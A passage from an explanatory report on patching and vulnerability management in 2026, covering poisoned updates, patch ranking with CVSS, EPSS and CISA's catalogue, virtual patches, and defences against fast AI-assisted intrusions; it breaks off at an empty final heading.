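Sites that had kept up to date were probably safer. When The Hacker News checked, WordPress was offering sites on 7.1.3 a partial package, which opens the gap only if it includes the installer files. It was offering sites updating from an older branch, such as 7.0.7, only the complete package, which always opens the gap.

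### Stolen keys and poisoned updates

An update system can install code on every machine it serves, which makes it valuable to attackers. UpdraftPlus, a backup plugin with more than four million installations, comes with a connection to UpdraftCentral, a service for managing many WordPress sites from one dashboard. On the weekend of 17–18 October 2026, attackers broke into the plugin maker's website and, the maker believes, reached its customer database. *TeamUpdraft security incident* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the database held the keys UpdraftCentral uses to send commands to its customers' sites.

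The attackers used the keys to install plugins containing backdoors. The security firm Patchstack saw this continue for 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Abuse UpdraftCentral Keys to Plant Backdoors on WordPress Sites* (2026). The sites accepted the commands because they carried valid signatures. Even fully patched sites did so, since the plugin was working as designed, according to IntelFusions' *Stolen UpdraftCentral keys used to plant WordPress malware* (2026).

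Only sites connected to the maker's cloud service were at direct risk, but some owners may not have known their site was connected. One recent version of the plugin selected the option to connect by default when the user linked an account.

As part of the remedy, the maker of UpdraftPlus released a version that cut every connection made before 22:00 British time on 18 October. Sites that updated automatically stopped accepting the stolen keys without any action from their owners. Reclaim Hosting's *UpdraftCentral (UpdraftPlus) Compromise* (2026) reports that the hosting company itself removed the stored keys from its customers' sites.

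Neither step removes an existing backdoor. Whittaker tells owners to log in to each site directly, look for unfamiliar administrators and plugins, change the passwords and, if anything looks suspicious, consider restoring a backup from before 17 October. Owners can also reduce the risk in advance by deleting unused remote-management connections.

In a *poisoned update*, the attacker puts malicious code into the new version. Digital signatures don't help if the attacker controls the system that builds and signs releases. Makers of WordPress plugins are one target. Uncanny Automator's *Security incident notice* describes a break-in on 12 June 2026, after which the company published a release it had verified as clean.

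Attackers also target software packages, the ready-made code that developers build into their own programs, often hundreds at a time. Many development tools fetch the newest version automatically. In September 2025 an attacker tricked the maintainer of several popular JavaScript packages, including chalk and debug, into giving away login details, then published malicious versions. In October 2026 The Hacker News reported on attackers who had taken over a project's release system using a leaked key, and on a copy of the official extension for Claude Code, a programming assistant, that contained a backdoor.

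### Installing at once or waiting a few days

The maintainer and the package registry removed the poisoned versions of chalk and debug within hours. A developer whose tools ignored any version less than a day old would not have received them. Many developers now set a waiting period, usually a few days, so that others have time to discover a poisoned version.

This contradicts the advice to install patches immediately, and the right choice depends on whether the new version repairs a flaw that attackers can use. Waiting to install a version that only adds features does little harm and protects against poisoning, but when a version repairs a serious flaw, every day of waiting can add a day of exposure. Few releases are poisoned, whereas attacks on a serious, well-publicised flaw are almost certain.

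| Update | Sensible rule |
|---|---|
| Operating systems, browsers and WordPress itself | Install automatically; large organisations use short stages |
| A plugin or package version that repairs a known flaw | Install at once, without the waiting period |
| A routine new version of a package | Wait three to seven days |
| Security software and anything else that can stop a machine from starting | Short stages, including for rule files |

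Operating systems and browsers are in the first row because a few large companies build and test them, and usually stage the releases themselves. By contrast, anyone can publish a software package, and its maintainer may be a single volunteer whose account is protected by one password.

Some tools can make the exception for security fixes automatically. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes package updates to developers, applies its waiting period (a "cooldown") to routine updates but not to security updates, which it identifies from a public database of advisories. This is safer than trusting the release notes, because an attacker who poisons a package can describe the new version as an urgent security fix. The oldest version that contains the fix is also safer to install than the newest, since more people have had time to look at it. The waiting period can still apply to other new packages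 that come with the fix, unless the fix depends on them.

One good objection to waiting periods is that if everybody waits, nobody is left to be the first victim and raise the alarm. Security firms reduce this problem by automatically scanning new packages as they appear, which they can do without installing them on a real system.

The other objection to waiting is harder to answer, because developers sometimes repair a flaw without mentioning it or without realising that it was a security problem. A defender's tools will then treat the new version as routine and delay installing it, while a system like exploit_agent, which examines the code itself, may work out what changed. Waiting periods should therefore be short. Three days would have been more than enough for chalk and debug, and each further day gives attackers more time to exploit flaws whose fixes were not labelled as security updates.

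## Choosing which patches to install first

Automatic updates don't suit servers that run old or custom-built programs a new version could break, or servers that can restart only at agreed times. Staff have to plan, install and check each patch for these systems, and organisations usually have more patches waiting than their staff can install in a day. The order should depend first on whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, and then on how likely they are to attack the flaw. Many organisations still rank patches mainly by the severity of the flaw, which is a poor guide to whether attackers can reach it or are likely to attack it.

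### From inventory to verification

Choosing which patches to install first starts with an inventory of every system, listing its software and versions, who maintains it and whether it is reachable from the internet. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says, "You cannot patch systems that you do not know exist." CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), from India's national computer emergency team, recommends that inventories also list the components inside each product, because a dozen programs may share one faulty library. It also recommends continuous monitoring of what outsiders can reach. A server can stay exposed to the internet if nobody closes a connection that was opened to give a supplier temporary remote access.

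Next, the organisation has to hear about a patch within hours. The UK Department for Education's *Vulnerability management policy* tells its teams to check every day for patches to the virtual machines they run. For internet-facing software, it is better to subscribe to the maker's alerts and send them to someone on duty at weekends. The public CVE list is not enough, because tools that read only the list miss CVE numbers that are already in public use but have no entry in it. Empirical Security, a firm that models attacks, counted at least 1,983 of these on 5 October 2026.

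The next step is to rank the patch, which should take minutes using rules the organisation has agreed in advance. Staff then test the patch on a copy of the system or a spare machine, checking the few functions the business cannot do without. According to Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC’s Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to test without delaying the rollout, for instance by starting with a small group of live machines.

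Before installing the patch, staff need a recent backup and a way to go back to the old version. Afterwards, they should check which version is running, since the new code may not take effect until a restart. They should also check that it is still the newest version, because a maker may have to replace its first patch, as PaperCut did. If attackers were already using the flaw, someone also has to look for intruders, because the patch will not remove any backdoor they left.

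### CVSS, the severity score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10, based partly on whether an attacker can use it over a network, how difficult that is and how much damage it allows. The score does not estimate how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. The security team Cisco Talos thinks most defenders still rely on CVSS too heavily, and points out that a flaw rated 9.8 that nobody exploits is a very different problem from one rated 7.2 that attackers are currently using.

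High scores are also too common to help much. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* says that patching everything rated 7.0 or higher means dealing with more than half of all published flaws.

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested how well CVSS and EPSS, which predicts attacks, pick out the flaws that are later listed as exploited. For each system, they reconstructed the flaws' scores as they stood 30 days after publication, selected the top 5%, and counted how many of those CISA added to its list of exploited flaws over the next 180 days.

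| | Published March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected (5%) | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Found by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Found by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

CVSS performed poorly in 2025 partly because so many flaws had the same score. After the flaws rated above 9.8, there were 1,678 places left for the 3,743 flaws rated exactly 9.8, and the researchers filled them by publication date. The best possible choice among those tied flaws would have brought the CVSS total to nine of the 40. In early 2026, the total could have been anywhere from one to five of the 11, depending on how ties were broken, so CVSS's lead of one over EPSS is not evidence that it works better.

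A CVSS score describes the flaw, not the attackers, so early attacks don't make it out of date. But after 30 days, 18% of the 2025 flaws and 8% of the early 2026 flaws still had no usable score. A score can also change when a different organisation rates the flaw. CVE-2025-68613 fell from 9.9 a week after publication to 8.8 three weeks later, which dropped it from the top 5%.

### EPSS, the estimate of attack

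The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model updates the estimate daily, using information such as the flaw's type and age, the software's maker and any published exploit code.

A low score can still add up to a considerable risk if the patch waits for long. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) extends the 30-day estimate to a year by assuming, naively, that it stays constant. For a score of 3.5%, that gives:

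$$1 - (1 - 0.035)^{365/30} \approx 35\%$$

The score rarely stays constant. CVE-2025-68613 had an EPSS score of 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after 30 days, and CISA listed it in March 2026, less than three months after publication. The score rose as more information came in, so anyone who checked it only in the first week would have seen little reason to hurry. *FORGE* (2026) cites earlier research which found that EPSS scores are often low or missing when serious flaws join CISA's list.

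Exploits written by AI could make this worse. The model partly relies on published exploit code, but a system like exploit_agent can write and use an exploit without publishing anything. The many broken exploits published for PHP2Shell could cause the opposite mistake if the model counts them as working.

EPSS v5, released on 15 June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Version 4 scored 0.514. Both figures come from Empirical Security, which helps build the model. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested version 4, so EPSS may now find more than it did in their test. Their test also started too late to cover the most dangerous days. The earlier of their two sets of scores was already a week old, and the mass attack on PaperCut began less than five days after the patch.

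### CISA's list of exploited flaws

CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog when it has evidence of attacks. On 5 December 2026 the catalog had 1,814 entries with deadlines, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports 4,599 entries in a broader list from VulnCheck.

A flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities is an emergency for anyone with an unpatched system, but CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have exploited it. WordPress patched a flaw in its updater on 28 October. The Hacker News reports that decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit it on 30 October, and CISA listed it on 3 November. An administrator who waited for the listing would have left the system unpatched for six days after the fix was available.

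CISA listed 70 of the 2025 flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data within a week of their publication, and added another 62 over roughly the next 29 weeks. The list therefore gave a prompt warning for about half of the flaws that ended up on it, counting from publication and not from the first attack, which the list does not record.

### SSVC and CISA's new directive

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. Someone answers a few questions about the flaw and the system, and the answers lead to an action or a deadline. The tree can use several kinds of evidence, so a decision doesn't have to wait for any one of them.

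CISA made a version of it compulsory for US civilian agencies in June 2026. Its earlier directive, BOD 22-01 from 2021, had created the list and generally gave agencies two weeks to fix newly listed flaws, or six months for old ones. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced it on 10 June, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and its exploitation. The new directive asks four questions:

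- Can outsiders reach the system over a public network?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker get total control of the system, or only partial control?

The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. "Check" means the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in.

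| System and flaw | On CISA's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable, total control | 3 days and check | 3 days |
| Exposed, automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, not automatable, total control | 3 days and check | 14 days |
| Exposed, not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal, automatable, total control | 3 days and check | 60 days |
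| Internal, automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal, not automatable | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The most important change is in the top right-hand cell, where an agency must now fix the most dangerous kind of flaw within three days even if nobody has reported an attack. The PaperCut flaws seem to belong in the top row. Patching them within three days would have been soon enough for the real campaign but not for a faster attacker.

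CISA publishes answers to all the questions in the tree except the one about exposure, which depends on the agency's own network. In *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, Garrity found in June that CISA's SSVC answers covered only 45.8% of CVEs. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing answers. When no answers are available, the safe course for an exposed system is to assume the worst answers and correct the deadline later.

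Progress in AI could also make some existing answers about automation wrong. A flaw counts as automatable if attackers can reliably automate every step from finding targets to running the exploit, and systems like exploit_agent are built to do much of that. Changing the answer from no to yes cuts the deadline for an exposed, unlisted flaw from 14 days to 3 if the flaw gives attackers total control, and from 60 days to 14 if it gives them partial control.

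Most flaws do not need this urgency. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports that when CISA tried the tree at one large agency, only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

### Official deadlines and actual patching times

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the full set of deadlines, but CISA has already been setting three-day limits. It listed the WordPress flaw on 3 November and gave agencies until 6 November to fix it, which was still nine days after the patch. Agencies do not always have to install the patch by the deadline, because they can also disable the vulnerable system or take it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*).

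India's guidance sets shorter limits but is not binding. Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* calls the 12-hour figure "indicative", and the legal site Mondaq notes that the guidance is not backed by statutory rule-making power.

| Guidance | Most urgent flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| US: CISA, June 2026 | 3 days | 14 days, 60 days or the next upgrade |
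| India: CERT-In, May 2026 | 12 hours if attackers already exploit the flaw on internet-facing systems; 1 day for other critical flaws exposed to outsiders | 3 days for critical flaws in important internal systems; 5 days for high-severity flaws |
| UK: NCSC, as of 2024 | 5 days for internet-facing services | Up to 14 days for internal systems |
| UK: Department for Education | Reduce the risk of critical issues within 24 hours | Complete the repair of critical issues within 14 days |

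The NCSC republished its guidance in May 2026, and SQ Magazine reports that the guidance's principles now begin with "update by default". On the same day, the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI finds more flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* says the NCSC advised organisations to patch devices at the edge of the network first and then work inwards.

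The education department's rule is the most realistic of these for a system that needs careful testing, because it separates reducing the risk from completing the repair. India's limits also allow for this distinction. When no patch exists, CERT-In recommends measures such as isolating the system or switching off the faulty feature, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Few organisations come close to any of these limits. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws on CISA's list. CyberScoop reports that they fully patched only 26% of those flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. According to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), the patching data included more than a billion records from four years of reports by the security firm Qualys.

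The median of 43 days probably understates how long organisations take to patch. If they fully patched only about a quarter of the flaws, the median can hardly include those still open. But "fully" is a strict standard, since a firm that patches 99 servers and forgets one presumably hasn't met it. Organisations can also patch much faster when a flaw makes the news, as many PaperCut users did.

### Why patching takes weeks

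Installing a patch may take an afternoon, but firms spend most of the time between its release and its installation waiting. Suppose a software maker releases a patch for a firm's accounting server on a Tuesday. The administrator sees it on Wednesday and tests it until Friday, because the accounting program works only with certain versions of the database. The committee that approves changes meets the following Tuesday. The server can go offline only on Sunday nights, so the administrator installs the patch that Sunday, 12 days after its release. If anything goes wrong that night, the firm may have to wait another week.

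An emergency rule agreed in advance would help by letting the administrator take an internet-facing server offline the same evening without asking the committee. Faster testing would not have helped here, because the committee would still have met on Tuesday.

Organisations also have more patches to install. Using Verizon's data, the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than the year before. The same few people have to deal with them, often alongside their other work. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers think the recent rise in break-ins through software flaws is due more to organisations falling behind on patching than to attackers' use of AI, but they expect new AI models to make the problem worse.

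### What AI tools can do for patching

There is much less evidence that AI speeds up patching inside organisations than that it speeds up exploits. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) says AI also makes automated repair and faster patching possible. SecurityBrief reports that FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, has urged companies to use defensive AI tools to shorten repair times. The first is a forecast and the second a recommendation, and neither measures the time saved.

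*FORGE* cites a study in which language models did one part of the ranking, answering SSVC's questions. The models consistently overestimated the danger and often disagreed with experts. Overestimating the danger puts too many patches in the urgent group, which defeats the purpose of ranking. Newer models may do better. VulnCheck says its automated system provides SSVC answers for 90% of flaws, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate the answers are.

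Martinuz and Ceravolo note that AI systems can also write patches, citing the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest. They add that analysis, testing and review still take resources. A firm that runs someone else's software usually has a patch already and needs to know whether installing it will break anything.

Automation is probably safest for tasks where a mistake would do little harm, such as matching new advisories to the inventory, drafting tests or reading the logs after an installation. CERT-In's blueprint recommends automating the sorting of alerts but keeping human approval for critical actions. That seems sensible for a payroll server, where a bad installation could do as much damage as an attack.

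### Ranking 300 patches

Suppose a firm has 300 patches waiting, each for a different system, and can install 40 a day, so it needs eight days to install them all. Eighty of the systems are reachable from the internet, and attackers already have working exploits for 24 of those 80, but the firm doesn't know which 24. Each day that one of those 24 systems remains unpatched counts as one exposed system-day, and a patch takes effect at the end of the day it is installed.

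If the firm ranks by severity alone, it installs 120 critical patches on days 1 to 3, 120 high-severity patches on days 4 to 6, and 60 medium ones after that. Suppose severity helps somewhat in identifying the 24 dangerous flaws, with 12 rated critical, nine high and three medium.

If it ranks by exposure and likelihood of attack, it patches all 80 internet-facing systems in the first two days, starting with the 40 that have the highest EPSS scores. Suppose those 40 include 18 of the 24.

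| Day | Exposed systems patched, by severity | Exposed systems patched, by exposure and likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Exposed system-days | 91 | 30 |

The second ranking removes two-thirds of the exposure with the same staff and amount of work. If a mass attack like the one on PaperCut began on day 5, nine systems would be vulnerable under the first ranking and none under the second.

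Most of the gain comes from knowing which systems face the internet, so an accurate inventory helps this firm more than better predictions would. If the firm ordered the 80 at random instead of by EPSS, the total would be about 36. Even if EPSS were wrong every time and put all 24 on the second day, the total would be 48, little more than half of 91.

This leaves all 220 internal systems unpatched until at least day 3. An intruder who is already inside could use their flaws to spread, as the PaperCut attacker's agents did with two Windows flaws from 2021. The firm should patch an internal flaw earlier if attackers are known to exploit it and it gives them total control, even if a few internet-facing systems then have to wait until day 3.

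### Patching everything at once

If AI can write an exploit for almost any flaw at little cost, past attacks become a weaker guide to future ones, and an organisation might do better to install every patch immediately than to rank them. Some evidence supports this. CVSS and EPSS together missed more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed, and Mythos Preview gained full control through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. In the example, ranking also cannot help against an attack in the first few hours, because all 24 systems are still vulnerable.

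But the firm can install only 40 patches a day. To install all 300 on the first day, it would need seven and a half times that capacity, or it would have to skip testing and risk breaking its own systems. Until it has that capacity, it will install some patches before others, and if it doesn't choose the order, the order will depend on chance or habit.

The objection is largely right for internet-facing systems, though. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* tells organisations to fix every critical and high-severity flaw on these systems. The firm in the example can patch all 80 within two days, so it should spend very little time debating their order. Ranking is most useful for the other 220, where most flaws can wait and staff time is better spent elsewhere.

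Ranking patches cannot make up for a permanent shortage of capacity. If 45 new patches arrive every day and a firm installs 40, the queue grows by 25 in a five-day week, and the lowest-ranked patches may never be installed. The firm then has to automate more of its updates, hire people or run less software. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, argues in Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* that faster patching is not enough and that organisations also need to expose fewer systems to the internet.

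## Protecting systems that cannot be patched in time

If a firm can't install a patch before attackers have an exploit, its quickest protection is to stop them from reaching the flaw. It can switch off the faulty function, restrict access from the internet, filter out attacks or disconnect the machine. Filtering is the most convenient but least dependable of these options. In a test of more than 360 flaws, the default rules of leading filters missed 52% of the exploits.

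These measures come too late if attackers are already inside, and in 2026 some intruders took over whole networks within minutes. A firm also needs defences that limit the damage whichever flaw the attackers used, and it has to check for intruders on any system it patched late.

### Four ways to block access to a flaw

The times in the table are rough, since they depend on the system and on who is on duty.

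| Measure | Time needed | Cost to the business | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the faulty function | Minutes, if the maker has named the function | People who use the function have to do without it | Attackers reach the same code another way |
| Restrict access from the internet | Minutes to a few hours | Outside users lose access or need a secure connection | Someone has left another route open |
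| Add a virtual patch | Minutes if a rule exists, otherwise days or weeks | Little, unless the rule blocks legitimate requests | Attackers vary their requests |
| Take the system offline | Minutes | The whole service stops | Other systems turn out to depend on it |

Switching off a function protects a system only if it stops the code from running, so a setting that just removes a menu button gives no protection. On a WordPress site, deleting a faulty plugin is safer than deactivating it, because a deactivated plugin's files stay on the server and attackers can sometimes call them directly. In either case, somebody should check from outside that the server refuses requests to the faulty code.

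An administrator can restrict access with a firewall rule that accepts connections only from the office or from staff using a VPN, an encrypted connection into the firm's network. Many print servers never needed to be open to the internet, and such a rule would have stopped the PaperCut attacker from reaching them directly. But the gateways that provide remote access have flaws too. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* describes an attempted attack on a Citrix gateway on 24 September 2026 through a flaw that was not yet public.

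Taking a system offline is as quick as the other measures, but it usually comes last because it costs the most, although some systems, such as a school's print server during the holidays, cost almost nothing to disconnect. Suppose a break-in would cost a firm $500,000 and the server would have to stay offline for 12 hours. If each hour of downtime costs $1,000, the shutdown costs $12,000, which is worth paying if the chance of a break-in during that time is more than 2.4%. For an online shop that loses $20,000 an hour, the shutdown costs $240,000, and the chance would have to be more than 48%.

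### How well virtual patches work

A *virtual patch* is a filtering rule placed in front of a vulnerable system to block attacks until the real patch is installed. For a website, the rule usually runs in a web application firewall, which inspects each request before passing it on.

Filtering works best when an attack looks different from normal use, as when a request contains program code where a name should be. It works badly against a missing permission check. In the library program, a request for somebody else's reservation looks just like a request for one's own, and the filter has no record of which reader made which reservation. In the excerpt Google published, exploit_agent was examining access controls, so filters may be weakest against some of the flaws that are easiest to exploit automatically.

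The 52% figure comes from Miggo, a security company that tested flaws a filter should have been able to block. According to Help Net Security's *More than half of public vulnerabilities bypass leading WAFs*, Miggo found that filter makers took an average of 41 days to publish a rule for a specific flaw. Rules tailored to each flaw with AI did much better. Miggo gives 91% both as the total coverage and as the share of missed exploits that such rules would catch. The second meaning would put total coverage at about 95%. Miggo promotes tailored rules as the solution, so these figures may be optimistic.

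The 41-day average probably hides large differences. Hosting companies had rules for the WordPress flaws known as wp2shell by the time the patch came out, but rules for less famous flaws presumably take much longer. Even a published rule may not block anything at first. Cloudflare (2026), which filters traffic for a large share of the web, lists a rule for a SolarWinds flaw in its schedule with the dates 30 March and 6 April and the entry "Log". This appears to mean that Cloudflare gives a week's notice and then has the rule only record matching requests for a period. Customers who need protection quickly may want to check that their rule is set to block.

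Attackers can also get past a rule that covers the right flaw. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, 2025) describes bypasses that exploit differences in how the filter and the website interpret the same request. The filter treats the request as harmless, but it becomes an attack when the website processes it. More than 90% of the websites in the study accepted two common formats for form data interchangeably, which lets an attacker choose the one the filter handles worse. A tool that checks requests against the web's technical standards stopped every bypass in the study. TechRadar's *Bad news* reports that when the security firm Ethiack tested 17 firewall configurations, bypasses succeeded much more often as the attacks became more complex.

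Filter rules can stop most mass attacks, which reuse the same few exploits, but someone who keeps trying variations may eventually get through. In December 2025, a critical flaw called React2Shell was disclosed in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The blog post *WAF Bypasses* reports that the hosting company Vercel blocked more than six million attempts to exploit it. Vercel also ran a $50,000 bounty programme, in which 116 researchers found 20 ways past the filter.

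AI agents make it cheap to keep trying. The PaperCut attacker's tools could retry a failed target for up to 100 rounds. If every variation had an independent 5% chance of passing a filter, 100 attempts would succeed with a probability of:

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Cloudflare's filter stopped the PaperCut agents at least once, according to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*.

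A rushed filter can also cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's network affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic it serves, for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare (2025)). TechInformed reports that engineers had been rolling out protection against the React flaw and had then changed an internal tool for testing filters. Cloudflare could fix the problem centrally, whereas after the CrowdStrike failure technicians had to repair many machines one by one. A virtual patch is therefore a reasonable way to gain a few hours or days, as long as somebody has set a date for installing the real patch.

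### Limiting the damage after a break-in

Only defences already in place can help in the first minutes of a fast intrusion, because staff need time to notice an alert and work out what it means. At the 12 organisations where the PaperCut attacker gained full control, it did so between five and 144 minutes after starting on the network.

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes a similar case at an internet provider, which Microsoft investigated. The intruders used CyberStrikeAI, an agent-based framework for penetration testing. They were querying customer records within seven minutes of the first recorded command and had put web shells on three more servers by minute 13, according to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026). Microsoft thinks AI sped up the attack but does not call it fully autonomous.

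Criminals also pass access on to each other faster. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites Mandiant's finding that the median time between a break-in and the handover to a second group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now installs the second group's malware in advance, so a break-in that looks minor can become serious before anyone has read the alert.

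#### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving each person and program only the rights they need. Some PaperCut victims ran the software on the domain controller, the server that manages logins for the whole Windows network, or under an account with administrator rights over that network. There, the attacker only had to create an account and make it an administrator. At other victims, the attacker found the login details of powerful accounts in the server's memory. Administrators can prevent this by never using those accounts on ordinary servers.

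The attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 compromised servers and deeper system secrets from 147. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still helps against AI-assisted attacks. But the attacker had not followed up on every victim, so the small number of complete takeovers is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems.

#### Separated networks

Dividing a network into parts, with firewalls between them, limits where an intruder can go next. A print server has to reach the printers and the login system, but it does not need to connect to payroll.

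Limits on outgoing traffic have to cover every server. At the internet provider, the intruders' direct connections to the outside failed, so within minutes they sent their traffic through a neighbouring server that could still connect out. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) also advises letting a database accept connections only from the applications that need it. That is sensible, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the first theft, because the intruders queried the database through the application's own access. An account that could fetch only a few customers' records at a time would have limited the loss.

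#### Strong logins and tested backups

The strongest login checks use a hardware key or passkey that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. These checks make stolen passwords much less valuable to an outsider, but they protect less against an intruder who is already on a server and reuses the login details stored there.

Backups help when attackers encrypt or destroy data, but they don't undo a theft. An intruder with administrator rights can delete any backup within reach, so at least one copy should be offline or impossible to change. Staff should also practise restoring it so they can fix any problems before an attack.

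Mandiant's guide by McWhirt, Dhake and colleagues (2026), *Proactive Preparation and Hardening Against Destructive Attacks*, covers all of these measures. It also recommends reducing the number of people who can wipe devices remotely, according to TechInformed's *Google refreshes destructive attack guidance for cloud control planes*. Otherwise, an intruder could use a firm's own management system to erase every laptop at once.

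### Checking a system that was patched late

*The global socket* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who install a remote-access tool on Linux servers so that they can return after the owner has patched the original flaw. If a server was reachable while attackers had an exploit, its owner should assume that they may have got in, even if the server seems to work normally.

Owners who patch late can still prevent the worst damage by checking promptly for intruders. The PaperCut attacker sometimes waited days between the first break-in and the next step, so an owner who found the intruder during that pause could have avoided losing the whole network.

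Before changing anything, an investigator should save the logs and a copy of the system. The search has to start before the patch's release if the flaw was a zero-day, and otherwise from the release at the latest, or from the public fix if the software is open source. Common signs are:

- new administrator accounts, or old accounts with new rights
- web shells and other files in the website's folders that nobody on the staff put there
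- a remote-access program with a harmless-looking name, or an unfamiliar scheduled task
- large transfers to an unknown address, or missing stretches in the logs

If a server's only logs are stored on the server itself, finding no signs of a break-in is weak evidence that none occurred, because an intruder could have deleted the logs. Copying logs to another machine as they are written avoids this problem.

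After a break-in, deleting the web shell is not enough. ThreatRoundup advises changing every database password and access key that the compromised application could read. Rebuilding the server from a clean copy is usually safer than trying to remove everything the intruder left.

### Detecting noisy AI attacks

AI attack frameworks are noisy for now, as Google's analysts noted, so defenders can look for specific patterns. An agent may try hundreds of passwords where a careful human intruder may try one and wait. It may also run commands in rapid bursts and repeat a failed command with a small change. At the internet provider, after a connection attempt with a six-second time limit failed, the agent tried again with a limit of eight seconds. Microsoft saw similar patterns in seven more intrusions, including ones at a government body and a national rail operator.

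Software can watch for these habits and respond before a person has read the alert:

| Trace | Possible automatic response |
|---|---|
| A web application starts a command shell | Isolate the server and alert someone |
| One machine causes a burst of failed logins | Block that machine from logging in anywhere |
| Somebody uses a decoy account that has no legitimate user | Isolate the machine it came from |
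| A server begins forwarding its neighbours' traffic | Block the new connections |

Decoy accounts work especially well against this type of attacker, because an agent that tries every password it finds will probably try the decoy's too. The response must also be fast. Software that isolates a server after one minute acts before even the fastest PaperCut takeover, but an administrator who first checks after 20 minutes may be too late.

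This kind of detection doesn't depend on knowing the flaw. GreyNoise's systems labelled the attempt on the Citrix gateway as malicious within seconds, although nobody had yet written a rule for that flaw. Most firms face a harder task, because GreyNoise's traffic went to a sensor meant to attract attackers. On a busy server, some legitimate programs also start command shells, and an automatic response could interrupt payroll. It is better to record these exceptions before turning on automatic responses, and to begin with servers where a short interruption would do little harm.

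The advantage may not last, since operators can tell their agents to work slowly, try fewer passwords or stop after a few failures. They can also change their tools. ThreatRoundup reports that the operator in the Microsoft case later switched to a renamed, modified version of ARTEX, which a rule looking for the old name could miss. Saxton (2026) writes in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* that attackers now rebuild malware as fast as defenders detect it, while a new detection rule can take weeks to go live in government. Rules based on behaviour should last longer than rules that recognise a particular file.

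### Equipment that cannot be updated

Some equipment never gets the patch. The maker may have gone out of business or ended support, or the owner may not be allowed to change the software without a new safety certification. A hospital scanner or factory controller can outlast its original operating system by many years, and it may cost far more to replace than an office computer.

The usual solution for a scanner is a separate network where it can exchange data only with the few systems it needs, such as the image archive. The scanner needs no email or web browsing, and the hospital can keep the maker's remote maintenance connection off except when an engineer is using it. An intruder who controls the archive can still reach the scanner, so the hospital should patch the archive first.

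Factory controllers need even stricter separation, since many older models have no password check and run any command they receive. If a factory only needs to read measurements from its machines, it can use a one-way link that physically cannot carry commands back. Staff also need a way to run or stop the machines by hand if they have to disconnect the network. Separation fails if someone plugs in an infected laptop or USB stick, so the factory has to control those too.

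Old routers, firewalls and VPN gateways have to face the internet to do their job, so an owner often can't shield them behind another device. GreyNoise had seen the server behind the PaperCut campaign attacking devices from Palo Alto, Ubiquiti, Citrix and SonicWall since early July. Turning off remote administration from the internet helps for a while, but the owner should replace the device once the maker stops issuing security fixes, and ideally buy the replacement before then. A replacement usually costs less than a scanner.

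### The first 24 hours for one server

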